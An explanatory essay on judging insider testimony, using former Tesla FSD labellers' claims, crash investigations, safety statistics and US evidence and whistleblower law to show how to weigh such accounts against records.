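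These figures don't show that the software is safer than a person. An FSD driver who brakes early may prevent the emergency system from activating, so the low rate reflects the software and its supervisor together. Tesla also acknowledges that it can't adjust its fleet figures for weather, traffic, time of day or difficulty, and drivers may avoid using FSD when the driving gets hard. To compare FSD with people, a labeller would therefore need a fair comparison group as well as the mileage.

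### Why memorable clips distort estimates

Memory can also distort an insider's sense of how often something happened. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people lists of 39 names and asked whether each list contained more men or more women. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, because those names were easier to recall. A clip of a car nearly hitting a child is also much easier to recall than one of a car stopping correctly, so a labeller who saw equal numbers of each would probably overestimate the number of near misses.

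Experienced professionals make errors of this kind about their own work. NASA ran a large survey that asked pilots to count safety-related events so that it could calculate rates and trends. *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Academies, 2009) found that even the flying hours pilots reported were often implausible. About 15% reported more than 150 hours in a 60-day period, which airline schedules and legal limits make unlikely, and a few reported 400 to 600, although 600 hours would mean flying ten hours every day. The National Academies considered the counts of rare events, such as engine failures, an equally serious problem. Most pilots reported none, so a few mistaken answers could greatly change the estimated rate. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports the assessment's conclusion that the survey should not be used to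 measure safety rates or trends.

Unlike the pilots, a former labeller talking to a reporter has no fixed period to recall and no questionnaire designed for counting, so "regularly" and "all the time" are best read as "more than a few times".

### What insiders know that totals hide

Insiders can still be good witnesses to what can go wrong. Aviation has relied on them for decades through a confidential system, funded by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, in which pilots, mechanics and controllers report safety problems to NASA. The FAA considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards that need further analysis, but warns that they should not generally be used to work out trends. Nobody verifies most of them, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

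One such report came from a pilot who noticed the wings oscillating in light turbulence on an aircraft fitted with winglets (upturned wingtips) after manufacture. The FAA then looked for similar incidents and found about 40 (NASA, 2021). The report was useful even though the pilot could not have known how common the problem was.

Totals can hide such a problem. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers while some of them were illegally passing stopped school buses. A pass that injures nobody doesn't appear in an injury crash rate. The Office of Senator Markey points out that federal crash reports omit incidents like these, as well as near misses with children. Tesla's fleet figures don't separate situations by difficulty. A labeller who has watched FSD fail to stop for a school bus therefore knows something important that the published figures don't show.

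A labeller's account can support the claim that a failure exists, and a single clearly remembered clip may be enough. It can also show the kind of failure, such as a car that never brakes rather than one that brakes late. If the labeller knows the dates and versions, the account can show that the failure persisted through several updates. Labellers are also good witnesses to how managers ranked a problem, since they know which projects they worked on and what their supervisors told them to leave. A labeller cannot establish from the clips how often the failure happens or whether the system is safer than human drivers.

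### Seven out of nine

According to Reuters, seven of the nine labellers would not trust FSD to drive them. One explained that they had "all seen it fail", and another said no payment would get him into a Tesla robotaxi. This was the investigation's most widely repeated finding. It covers only nine people, but readers could easily mistake it for a survey in which 78% of Tesla's labellers rejected the product.

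Reuters didn't present it as a survey. Tesla's Utah office alone had about 300 labellers around the time of the Austin launch, and high turnover means many more people have done the job. Even if the nine had been a random sample, the true share of labellers who distrusted FSD could plausibly have been from about 40% to 97%.

It matters more that the nine people Reuters interviewed were not a random sample. They had all left Tesla and agreed to speak to a reporter, and people with a complaint are probably more willing to do so. If only 30 of 300 labellers distrusted FSD, Reuters could still have found seven out of nine who did by reaching seven of those 30 and two of the other 270. The sample could also understate distrust if labellers who distrusted FSD kept quiet for fear of legal trouble. The article doesn't report what the other two interviewees thought, so we can't assume they trusted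 FSD.

The statement does show that at least seven people who had watched FSD closely were unwilling to rely on it, which deserves some weight. They knew its errors in more detail than almost any customer, and Reuters notes that labellers annotate good driving as well as bad, so they had presumably seen it succeed too. But their expertise is in recognising errors, and a decision about whether to ride also depends on how often errors occur. An emergency-room nurse who refuses to ride a motorcycle is in a similar position. She is right that motorcycles are dangerous, but the evidence for that is the number of deaths per mile, which she can't learn from her patients.

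It is also unclear whether the seven were refusing to let FSD drive them even while they sat behind the wheel and watched the road, or only when they weren't supervising it, such as while asleep in the back seat. If they meant only unsupervised driving, they agree with Tesla, whose website warns that the system requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

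## Checking an insider's claims against records and other accounts

Knowing what an insider could have observed still leaves the question of whether their account is true. One way to check it has four steps:

1. Split the account into single claims, since some may be true and others false.
2. Work out what people outside the company would expect to find if each claim were true.
3. Look for records that somebody made for another purpose, such as a crash report or a staff roster.
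4. Count the independent witnesses and consider their motives.

The invented statement "FSD speeds all the time because nobody at Tesla cares" contains three claims: that FSD breaks speed limits, that it does so often, and that engineers know and choose not to fix it. Anyone with a GPS logger can test the first claim, and can test the second with enough driving. Testing the third requires internal messages or task lists, so evidence for the first two is not enough to prove it.

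The third step provides corroboration, which is support from a source independent of the person who made the claim. For example, a roster printed in March can't have been written to support either side in an argument that began in July.

The table applies these steps to the main claims that former Tesla labellers made to Reuters.

| Claim | What outsiders would expect to find if it is true | Support so far |
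|---|---|---|
| FSD often speeds | Speeds above the limit in tests with default settings | Strong for low-speed zones |
| Engineers gave speeding low priority | Speeding that lasts through many updates, or features that allow it | Some, but there are other explanations |
| Sunlight can disable FSD's cameras | Crashes or shutdowns in glare | Strong for the weakness, none for the clip described |
| FSD fails at rail crossings | Videos and complaints from drivers | Good |
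| News reports prompted the rail-crossing project | A start date soon after the reports | None, because the date is not public |
| FSD fails to stop for some school buses | Failures in staged tests | Good for 2025, mixed for later versions |
| FSD gives motorcyclists too little space | Similar trouble in outside tests | Some |
| FSD nearly hit pedestrians, including children | Close calls over a very large number of miles | Short tests can't settle it |
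| Tesla prepared its launch routes in detail | Local footage, labels and fixes | Indirect only |
| Progress on the internal screens was uneven | Saved copies of the figures | No public record |

### Speeding

The best outside evidence on speeding comes from Brussels. A Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists drove a new Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. FSD broke the limit on 16 of the 29 road sections tested with a 30 km/h limit (55%), according to Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). The driver had not asked for extra speed, as Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that the car was in Standard mode with its speed offset at zero.

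The group gives an average speed of 44 km/h on the sections where FSD broke the limit. Auto.cz explains that this is the average of the highest speed reached on each section, so the car's typical speed was lower. The testers also drove some sections more than once, which gave the car more chances to break the limit there.

The car displayed the wrong speed limit on about 90% of the sections, which explains part of the result. Often it read a 30 km/h sign correctly, then switched to 50 a few seconds later and set its speed to match. A Citroën C3 read every sign correctly on the same roads, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*, so the signs were clear enough.

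The test therefore supports the claim that FSD speeds, but it is weak evidence on whether engineers tolerate speeding, because a car that uses the wrong limit will speed however much its engineers care. The labellers' claim about priorities has stronger support. newmobility.news' *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla* (2026) reports that Sweden's Transport Administration urged the EU to vote against FSD unless Tesla disabled a feature that allows speeding. That feature is deliberate, so the speeding it allows can't be blamed on a misread sign.

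In September 2026 Tesla released a study which found that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). This is compatible with the Belgian result, because if most drivers do 44 in a 30 zone, a car that matches the traffic is also breaking the speed limit.

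NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) cites three social media videos and four incidents in the agency's database, which a reader could take to mean seven incidents. NHTSA's file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists only four incidents, three of which are the videos. The fourth is a complaint, possibly the petition itself, so all four may have come from one person. The file covers an estimated 1,000 robotaxis and lists no crashes. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation.

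An Australian test offers better evidence on school zones. Zuduo Zheng, a transport engineer at the University of Queensland, used FSD daily with colleagues for more than 100 days. In *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (2026), he reports that they had to intervene more than 90% of the time where limits applied only at certain hours, as in school zones. Once, the car obeyed a school limit in the evening, long after lessons had ended. This suggests that the system has trouble telling when a limit applies, rather than a tendency to speed.

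### Glare, rail crossings and school buses

Readers can check an insider's claims about FSD in poor visibility against NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras' view was degraded, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents.

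This supports the labellers' general claim that light can stop the cameras from working properly. But they described a clip in which a reflection from a watch shut FSD down, which at least alerts the driver to a problem. In the crashes NHTSA examined, the software kept running when it shouldn't have.

The file also shows that an official count can depend on the company's own data. Tesla told NHTSA that "internal data and labeling limitations" had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes. The agency thinks crashes may have gone unreported as a result, so a low number in this file could reflect poor labelling rather than good driving.

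Evidence about how Tesla's FSD handles rail crossings comes mainly from drivers. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that six drivers told NBC News about problems, four of them with video, and that NBC found seven more videos online. NHTSA confirmed that it had raised the matter with Tesla. Two senators then demanded a formal investigation. Their letter, from Senator Markey's office (2025), relies mostly on NBC's reporting and adds no new witnesses.

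The following month NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, mostly involving red lights and wrong lanes. The investigation covers rail crossings, but the file gives no count for them. Zheng also had trouble at a crossing. The car ahead stopped near the tracks, and he braked hard in case FSD left his own car on them.

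None of this tests the claim that news reports prompted Tesla's project on crossings. The senators' letter cites an Ohio crash that reached the news in May 2024, well before NBC's investigation, so the project could have started before, between or after these reports. An email giving the project's start date would help more than additional videos.

In June 2025, the Dawn Project, a campaign group, staged a demonstration in Austin with a stopped school bus and a child-sized mannequin. The group reports that the Tesla passed the bus and hit the mannequin in all eight runs (Dawn Project, 2026). This shows that the failure was repeatable, but because every run used the same scene, the result is closer to one test than to eight. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, campaigns against FSD and runs a company that sells software to carmakers. Someone else should therefore repeat the test, though his interests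 don't justify assuming that he faked it.

Tesla has since updated FSD. School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026) describes better detection of flashing lights and stop signs, and user videos of cars stopping and waiting reliably. But drivers choose which videos to post, so the videos can't show how often the current software fails. NHTSA's file on traffic violations does not mention school buses.

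The evidence on pedestrians partly favours Tesla. The Belgian testers, who had reason to look for faults, found FSD cautious and courteous around pedestrians. But even if they had seen no near misses in 400 km, the true rate could be as high as one per 130 km by the rule of three, so their test can't refute the account of labellers who watched clips from an entire fleet. Dutch testing found that FSD did not detect motorcyclists reliably, according to newmobility.news. This fits the labellers' account, although failing to detect a motorcyclist and passing too close to one are different errors.

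### Route preparation and the internal screens

In October 2026 an investor asked Tesla why it used other companies' maps, naming speed limits, parking and common routes as FSD's biggest problems. Ashok Elluswamy agreed that Tesla should not depend on those maps and said it was building its own from fleet data, as UA.News' *Tesla is creating its own maps for FSD* (2026) reports.

These remarks are not an admission that the former labellers were right about Austin, because a navigation map made automatically from customers' cars is different from months of filming and hand-labelling in one district, and a plan from 2026 can't show what staff did in 2025. The remarks are more useful for explaining the Belgian result, since an outdated map is a plausible reason for a car to replace a correctly read 30 with a 50.

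NHTSA's file on traffic violations contains a better clue. Several cars had run red lights at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and the agency understood that Tesla had "taken action to address the issue at this intersection". So Tesla does sometimes fix a problem at a particular place. The file has no details of how it does this, and fixing a known fault is much less work than preparing a whole service area.

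Nobody outside Tesla can check what the two screens in the Utah office displayed. The nearest substitute is two tests by AMCI Testing, an independent firm. In 2024 its drivers had to intervene about once every 13 miles, according to InsideEVs. After another 1,000 miles in 2026, the firm reported dramatic improvement in how FSD controlled the car, but persistent navigation errors (Cannon, 2026, *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*). FSD could have improved steadily between the tests or repeatedly got better and worse, so the labeller's claim about the screens and a large overall improvement can both be true.

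### How much agreement is worth

Several former employees made some of these claims. Their agreement is much stronger evidence if they learned about the matter separately.

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Suppose that before anyone speaks, the odds are 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance of truth. An insider then makes the claim, and people in that position are four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. The rule for updating is

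new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 4 = 1

The odds are now even. If nine people make the claim independently, each of them multiplies the odds by four:

1/4 × 4⁹ = 65,536

That is about 65,000 to 1. But if all nine are repeating one story that went round the office, they count as only one account, and the odds are still even.

Even a small chance that the insiders are repeating one story greatly weakens their combined evidence. Suppose 80% of insiders would make the claim if it were true and 20% if it were false, so the ratio is still four, but there is a 1% chance that all nine are repeating one story. The odds that the claim is true then fall from 65,000 to 1 to about 18 to 1, because with so many witnesses the main risk is a mistake they share.

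The former labellers fall between the two extremes. Many presumably worked in the same office, and two people who remember a car passing a school bus may have watched the same clip. One described speeding by cars in "Mad Max" mode, and another described a car speeding in a 25 mph zone. These different details suggest that they were not just repeating each other, and a reporter can test this by asking each person for dates, teams and the type of road.

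Anonymous witnesses are also hard to count, because the same person may have spoken to more than one publication. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former labellers in 2024, and Reuters interviewed nine former ones in its later investigation. Adding these to get 26 witnesses could count some people twice. Senator Markey's office also quoted labellers in a letter to NHTSA, but it took the quotations from Reuters, so the letter does not corroborate the labellers' accounts.

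The number of people the reporters approached also matters, because nine accounts from ten people are much stronger evidence than nine from 300. Suppose the reporters contacted 300 former labellers, of whom 3% would make a certain claim even if it were false and 12% would make it if it were true. We would then expect about nine accounts if the claim is false and 36 if it is true. It would be unfair to apply this calculation directly, since people stay silent for many other reasons.

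How likely a claim is to be true also depends on its starting odds. Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses, so the same claim about FSD was fairly plausible before any labeller made it. If the odds started even, a single account of the same quality would raise them to 4 to 1.

### Motives

A motive to lie makes an account weaker evidence because the person might have given it even if it were false. Suppose a former employee with a grudge would make a claim 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio drops from four to two, so odds of 1 to 4 that the claim is true rise only to 1 to 2. The account is still evidence, and would be worthless only if the person were equally likely to make the claim whether or not it was true.

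Companies most often cite dismissal as the motive for an insider's claims. Dismissal can cause resentment, but a company may also dismiss someone for raising a real problem. It helps to check whether the person made the same claim before losing the job. A lawsuit, such as Javier Medrano's claim for lost pay, adds a financial motive, but it also commits the person to a detailed account that the company can challenge.

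A former employee who still owns Tesla shares stands to lose money if damaging claims spread, so their criticism is a little more credible. Someone who has bet on the share price falling has the opposite incentive. Reuters doesn't report whether its nine labellers held any shares, though that would have been reasonable to ask.

Fear of reprisal mostly keeps people quiet. It also leads those who do speak to ask for anonymity, which makes their accounts harder to check. Speaking despite the risk is some evidence that an insider is sincere, but a sincere insider can still be mistaken.

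Reporters have motives as well. A story about dangerous cars attracts more readers than one about safe cars, and a reporter looking for failures will probably ask about them. Still, seeking out critics is a normal way to investigate a secretive company.

### Tesla's safety statistics

The same steps apply to the company's claims. For much of 2025, Tesla's leaders said that cars using its driver assistance were ten times safer than human drivers. That combines a claim about Tesla's crash rate, one about everyone else's, and one that the software explains the difference. Tesla's chief financial officer made the motive explicit by telling investors that a car "being 10x safer" would drive sales.

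Tesla's crash comparison was faulty. According to Reuters, Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison using only airbag crashes in both sets of figures. Tesla's advantage shrank from about ten times to about three, and two other researchers checked the calculation.

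Benedetti warned that even this doesn't make FSD three times safer, because other problems remain:

- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8. Newer cars of most brands have safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, that older ones lack.
- Tesla counts a crash if FSD was on within five seconds of it. Federal rules require companies to report crashes within 30 seconds, so a driver who takes over ten seconds before hitting something drops out of Tesla's figures.
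- As with Tesla's emergency-braking figures, drivers choose when to use FSD and supervise it while it is on.

In November 2025 Tesla improved the calculation by removing the older Autopilot system, and it reduced its claim to seven times safer. It kept the mismatched airbag comparison. If that comparison still inflates the result threefold, the advantage is closer to 2.3 times before the other corrections.

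This means Tesla's figure can't establish whether FSD is safer than ordinary driving, or by how much, though it doesn't show that FSD is more dangerous. Norway's roads authority made a similar point when it called the statistics "self-produced" and hard to match with official ones, according to newmobility.news. Federal crash data also start with reports from the company. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of late crash reports from Tesla. The company blamed a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed.

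Tesla has some independent support. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW had much less to gain from a good result than Tesla did. Still, 1,000 runs without a serious failure would be consistent with a failure rate of one in 330, so tests on this scale can catch common faults but can't measure a crash rate.

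Tesla's critics make statistical mistakes too. The Dawn Project attributes 59 deaths to Tesla's self-driving software, but the federal data it cites cover crashes in which the technology was involved, whether or not it caused them.

### The email inside Uber

On 13 March 2018, five days before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed Uber executives and lawyers. He warned that the test cars were routinely in accidents, that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some operators lacked proper training. He wanted a smaller fleet with two people in each car. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December.

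This email is unusually good evidence because Miller wrote it before Herzberg's death, so he could not have been using her death to get revenge. He worked for another self-driving company by the time the email became public, but that can't have changed what he had already written.

Miller's claims still need separate checks. In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in self-driving mode over about 18 months, or about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. Damage every other day would mean about 14 a month. Both counts could be right, since Miller's may have included scrapes and cars that people were driving themselves. His email is therefore poor evidence that Uber's software crashed every other day. His warning about the operators is much better supported, because the NTSB found that Uber had supervised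 them badly.

A warning that comes true also looks more impressive in hindsight. Large companies receive many warnings, and newspapers mostly publish the ones that came before a disaster.

### The Tesla Files

In May 2023 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on about 100 gigabytes of leaked internal Tesla data, which it called the Tesla Files. The source was Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla service technician in Norway. The files included more than 2,400 customer complaints about cars accelerating on their own and more than 1,500 about brakes, dating from 2015 to early 2022.

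Tesla's lawyer blamed a "disgruntled former employee" for the leak. Other people could check the files, so Krupski's feelings matter little to whether they are real. Handelsblatt asked researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, to look for signs of forgery, and they found none. Handelsblatt's reporters also called customers named in the files. Tesla treated the leak as a theft of confidential data, which suggests the files are real.

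But genuine files can contain mistaken complaints. The leaked files show that thousands of customers reported a problem and that Tesla recorded their complaints, not that the cars were at fault. NHTSA (2026) later rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas. The agency had found only a handful of relevant collisions, and in those the vehicle data showed that the cars had responded properly to their drivers' actions.

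### The crash in Katy

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was engaged. Within a week the woman's family sued Tesla and the driver, repeating his statement in their lawsuit before investigators had confirmed it (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

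According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data showed that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. His statement was therefore partly right but badly misleading about why the car was going so fast.

Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* presented the findings as contradicting early reports that the system was engaged, but the NTSB confirmed that the driver had engaged it.

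The driver was not an insider, but his statement raises the same problem. He had an obvious motive to blame the software, and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. That motive was a reason to look for records, and the pedal data contradicted him. The data come from a system that Tesla designed, so they aren't wholly independent of the company. Security footage separately showed the car going straight through the junction. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why he pressed the pedal.

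### What silence is worth

Four days after the Katy crash, Tesla announced that the driver had pressed the accelerator, and Covering Katy notes that the NTSB's data later matched this account. Tesla can respond quickly when the facts help it, but it did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about the labellers' claims. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla also redacted its explanations in reports on two fatal crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on.

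A company's silence about an accusation is usually weak evidence that the accusation is true. Suppose Tesla publishes the data from 30% of the crashes where they show its software wasn't at fault, and never when they don't. It would then stay silent about 70% of the first group and all of the second. If we start with a 50% chance that the software was at fault, silence raises it only to about 59% (odds of 10 to 7). Silence is even weaker evidence for the labellers' claims, because Tesla ignores most questions from the press, including easy ones.

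Records that a company has to hand over are more useful than those it chooses to release, because it can't withhold the unfavourable ones. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that, in a New Jersey crash that killed an 82-year-old man, Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on when the car ran a stop sign.

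## How courts, regulators and newsrooms treat insider evidence

Courts, regulators and newsrooms ask different questions about an insider's account, so the same account can convince one of them and fail to convince the others. Suppose a former labeller says that she reviewed a clip of FSD driving past a stopped school bus, that Tesla's executives knew about such failures, and that the company fired her for complaining. A jury in a crash case would decide whether a defect caused that crash. A judge in a shareholder suit would ask whether the executives had deliberately misled investors, and the Labor Department would ask why she lost her job. NHTSA would want to know whether the clip pointed to a defect worth investigating, and an editor would want to know whether her story was reliable enough to print.

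### What a witness can tell a jury

US federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have similar rules. Under Rule 602, a witness can testify about something only if there is evidence that she has personal knowledge of it. Her own testimony can be that evidence. A labeller could describe the clips she reviewed, but not the ones that went to another team.

Federal Rule of Evidence 701 allows ordinary witnesses to give opinions based on what they perceived, but not opinions that require specialised knowledge. A test operator could say that the car seemed to be going too fast to stop, but only an expert under Rule 702 could say that the model failed because it had trained on too few school buses. The side that calls an expert has to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on enough data and on a reliable method, properly applied. A former engineer might have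 the expertise but lack the data, which stayed with the company.

Rule 1002 is another obstacle, because anyone who wants to prove what a recording shows normally has to produce it. An exception would let the labeller describe the clip from memory if Tesla, as the opposing side, had the clip, knew it would be an issue at the trial and still didn't produce it.

The rules also restrict hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. The usual objection is that the other side can't question the person who made it. Whether an insider's statement counts as hearsay can depend on when they made it. Suppose the labeller messaged her supervisor in March, "FSD passed another school bus", and told a reporter the same thing in June, after leaving Tesla. Someone suing Tesla could use the March message, because Rule 801(d)(2)(D) exempts a statement offered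 against an employer if an employee made it about a matter within their job while they still held that job. The June interview is hearsay, so she would normally have to testify herself. Robbie Miller's email about Uber's test cars would probably qualify for the exemption, since he was still a manager there when he wrote it.

A statement can qualify for this exemption without being accurate. Courts generally don't require the employee to have seen the event, so a second-hand claim in a work email can sometimes be shown to a jury when a careful eyewitness account in a newspaper cannot. A lawyer can also use the March message to show that Tesla had received a warning, whether or not the warning was correct.

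### Sworn testimony about Tesla's 2016 video

The *Deposition of Ashok Elluswamy* (2022) is one of the most useful insider accounts of Tesla's self-driving work. Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, had to answer questions in a lawsuit by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 crash involving Autopilot. In a deposition, a witness testifies under oath before trial, with lawyers for both sides present.

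The family's lawyer asked Elluswamy about a 2016 promotional video. Its caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself. Elluswamy testified that Tesla had used 3D mapping on a predetermined route, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). He agreed that the video did not show what a production car could do at the time.

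The New York Times had already reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources. The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* notes that the newspaper interviewed 19 employees, and that two of them, both Autopilot engineers, said Tesla had planned the route in advance. Readers in 2021 had to trust the newspaper's judgement of those sources. The deposition added a named witness who risked prosecution if he lied and had good reason to protect Tesla. Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* (2023) reports that he had also been on the team that made the video, so he was in a position to know how it was made.

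His explanations deserve less weight than his admissions because they help his employer, although they may be sincere. He said the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", and that he saw no safety problem with Autopilot if drivers paid attention.

The lawyers chose Elluswamy, so he was not self-selected like people who volunteer to talk to reporters. But a deposition covers only what the lawyers ask about. His answers about the video couldn't show what caused Huang's crash, which the NTSB attributed to driver distraction and Autopilot's limitations. Tesla settled with the family in April 2024, so no jury weighed his testimony.

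### Unnamed former employees in shareholder suits

Shareholders who sue for fraud have to pass a difficult test before they can demand the company's documents. Under a 1995 law, their complaint must state facts that support a "strong inference" that the defendants lied intentionally or were extremely reckless, a state of mind lawyers call scienter. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true, compares the inference of fraud with innocent explanations, and dismisses the case if an innocent explanation is more convincing.

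Shareholders' lawyers interview former employees and cite them under labels such as "Confidential Witness 1". The leading decision on such witnesses in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, concerns Digimarc, a maker of secure identity documents. Digimarc had admitted overstating its earnings by about $2.7 million. Its shareholders alleged that the overstatement was deliberate, and relied heavily on six unnamed witnesses.

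Judge Bybee (2009), in *Zucco Partners, LLC v. Digimarc Corporation*, applied a test with two steps. First, the complaint must describe each witness in enough detail to show that a person in that job would probably know what the witness claims to know. Second, the statements that pass the first step must themselves point to scienter. Judges also consider how detailed and plausible the statements are, how many witnesses there are and whether other evidence supports them. The complaint described the witnesses' jobs well enough, but their evidence still fell short:

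| Former employee | Claim | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources manager who left in 2002 | Senior finance staff decided how to record costs | Had no first-hand knowledge of finance and left before the events |
| Controller who left in mid-2002 | Staff were improperly changing recorded working hours in 2003 | Heard it from unnamed employees after leaving |
| Financial analyst | A division president told staff to charge working time to the wrong projects | Heard it from a colleague and gave no details of projects or people |
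| Vice-president for supplies | The finance chief "had to have known" about false inventory figures | Gave a conclusion without showing how they knew it |
| IT employee | A manager gave orders to remove an approval step from the time-recording software | Had first-hand knowledge, but the change could have been innocent |

Hearsay does not automatically disqualify a witness at this stage, but it can make the account too unreliable to count. Some other courts are stricter. Bybee cites an appeals court in Chicago that discounts unnamed witnesses because they could be lying or might not exist.

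The test is a reasonable way to check what insiders could have known, but claims that fail it can still be true. Digimarc's financial accounts were wrong, but the complaint failed because it did not show that executives had deliberately falsified them.

The shareholder suit over Tesla's self-driving claims, originally Lamontagne v. Tesla, failed in a similar way. Investors alleged that Tesla and Elon Musk had misled them from 2019 to 2023. A district judge dismissed the suit in September 2024, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), a short ruling that does not set a precedent. The judges accepted that two of the unnamed witnesses reported "first-hand observations", but the investors relied on speculation about what Musk knew and when. Musk had said he was deeply involved in the engineering, but the complaint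 didn't connect that involvement to anything he had learned that contradicted his statements.

To fill that gap, the investors would have needed something like a test report sent to Musk or a witness from a meeting where he heard the results. Similarly, the labellers who told Reuters that priorities changed on Musk's orders would need to explain how they knew the orders came from him.

The investors also failed to show that the statements were false. The Ninth Circuit read Musk's safety claims as comparing a driver who uses the technology with one who doesn't. On that reading, evidence that drivers often have to intervene doesn't contradict the claims. The judges did not decide whether the software was safe or whether the former employees were right about it. They refused to reconsider the case in January 2026, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving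 Technology* (2026) reports.

Car buyers had more success with a different legal question. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed some of them to sue Tesla as a group (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). The judge considered whether buyers were likely to have seen the same statement about hardware on Tesla's website, a question that doesn't depend on what Musk knew. The decision did not establish that the statement was false.

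### Retaliation claims

A worker can win a retaliation case without proving that the car was dangerous. The U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing motor vehicle safety information*, which covers carmakers' employees and applies to claims such as Javier Medrano's, protects workers who report a defect or an alleged violation to their employer or the government. It also protects workers who object to an activity they "reasonably believed" broke federal vehicle-safety law. Under similar laws, courts usually ask whether the worker sincerely held the belief and whether a reasonable person with the same training could have shared it.

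The worker must then show that the complaint was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, though it need not be the main reason. The employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the worker anyway, but it needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than "more likely than not".

If Tesla fired a test operator for reporting that a new FSD version can't detect school bus stop arms, he could win a retaliation case even if engineers later showed that the fault was only in the display. Another operator might be right about the stop arms and lose because Tesla had already decided to dismiss him for repeatedly missing shifts.

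A valid complaint can also fail because it is filed late. The worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within 210 days of the complaint. Medrano lost his job on 1 May 2025, so he had until 28 October 2025 to complain to the department. If he missed that deadline, Tesla could ask the court to dismiss his claim, even if the company had run the Houston tests badly.

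The law covers violations of federal vehicle-safety law, but running a red light breaks a state traffic law. It might therefore not protect an operator who objected only to letting the car run red lights, unless he linked this to a defect in the vehicle. The law also refers to employees of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships, so it may not cover an operator who works for an outside staffing contractor.

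### NHTSA's whistleblower programme

Congress created rewards for vehicle-safety whistleblowers in 2015 to get information from insiders "as early as possible", in the words of *Senate Report 114-13*. Under the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower incentives and protections*, NHTSA can pay current and former employees and contractors between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in an enforcement case with penalties above $1 million. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects them from retaliation, they usually have to use it first unless, for example, they reasonably expect retaliation anyway.

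Information must be original to qualify for a reward. A labeller could not claim one by sending NHTSA the Reuters article unless she had been one of Reuters' sources for the information. A person who submits facts that another whistleblower has already reported gets nothing. This encourages people to come forward quickly but gives a second witness no financial reason to confirm the account.

A reward gives people a motive to exaggerate. The law limits this by rewarding only information that leads to a successful case and by making deliberate lies a crime. Some valuable tips also earn nothing, such as a labeller's report that led Tesla to fix the school bus problem through a software recall, if NHTSA imposed no penalty.

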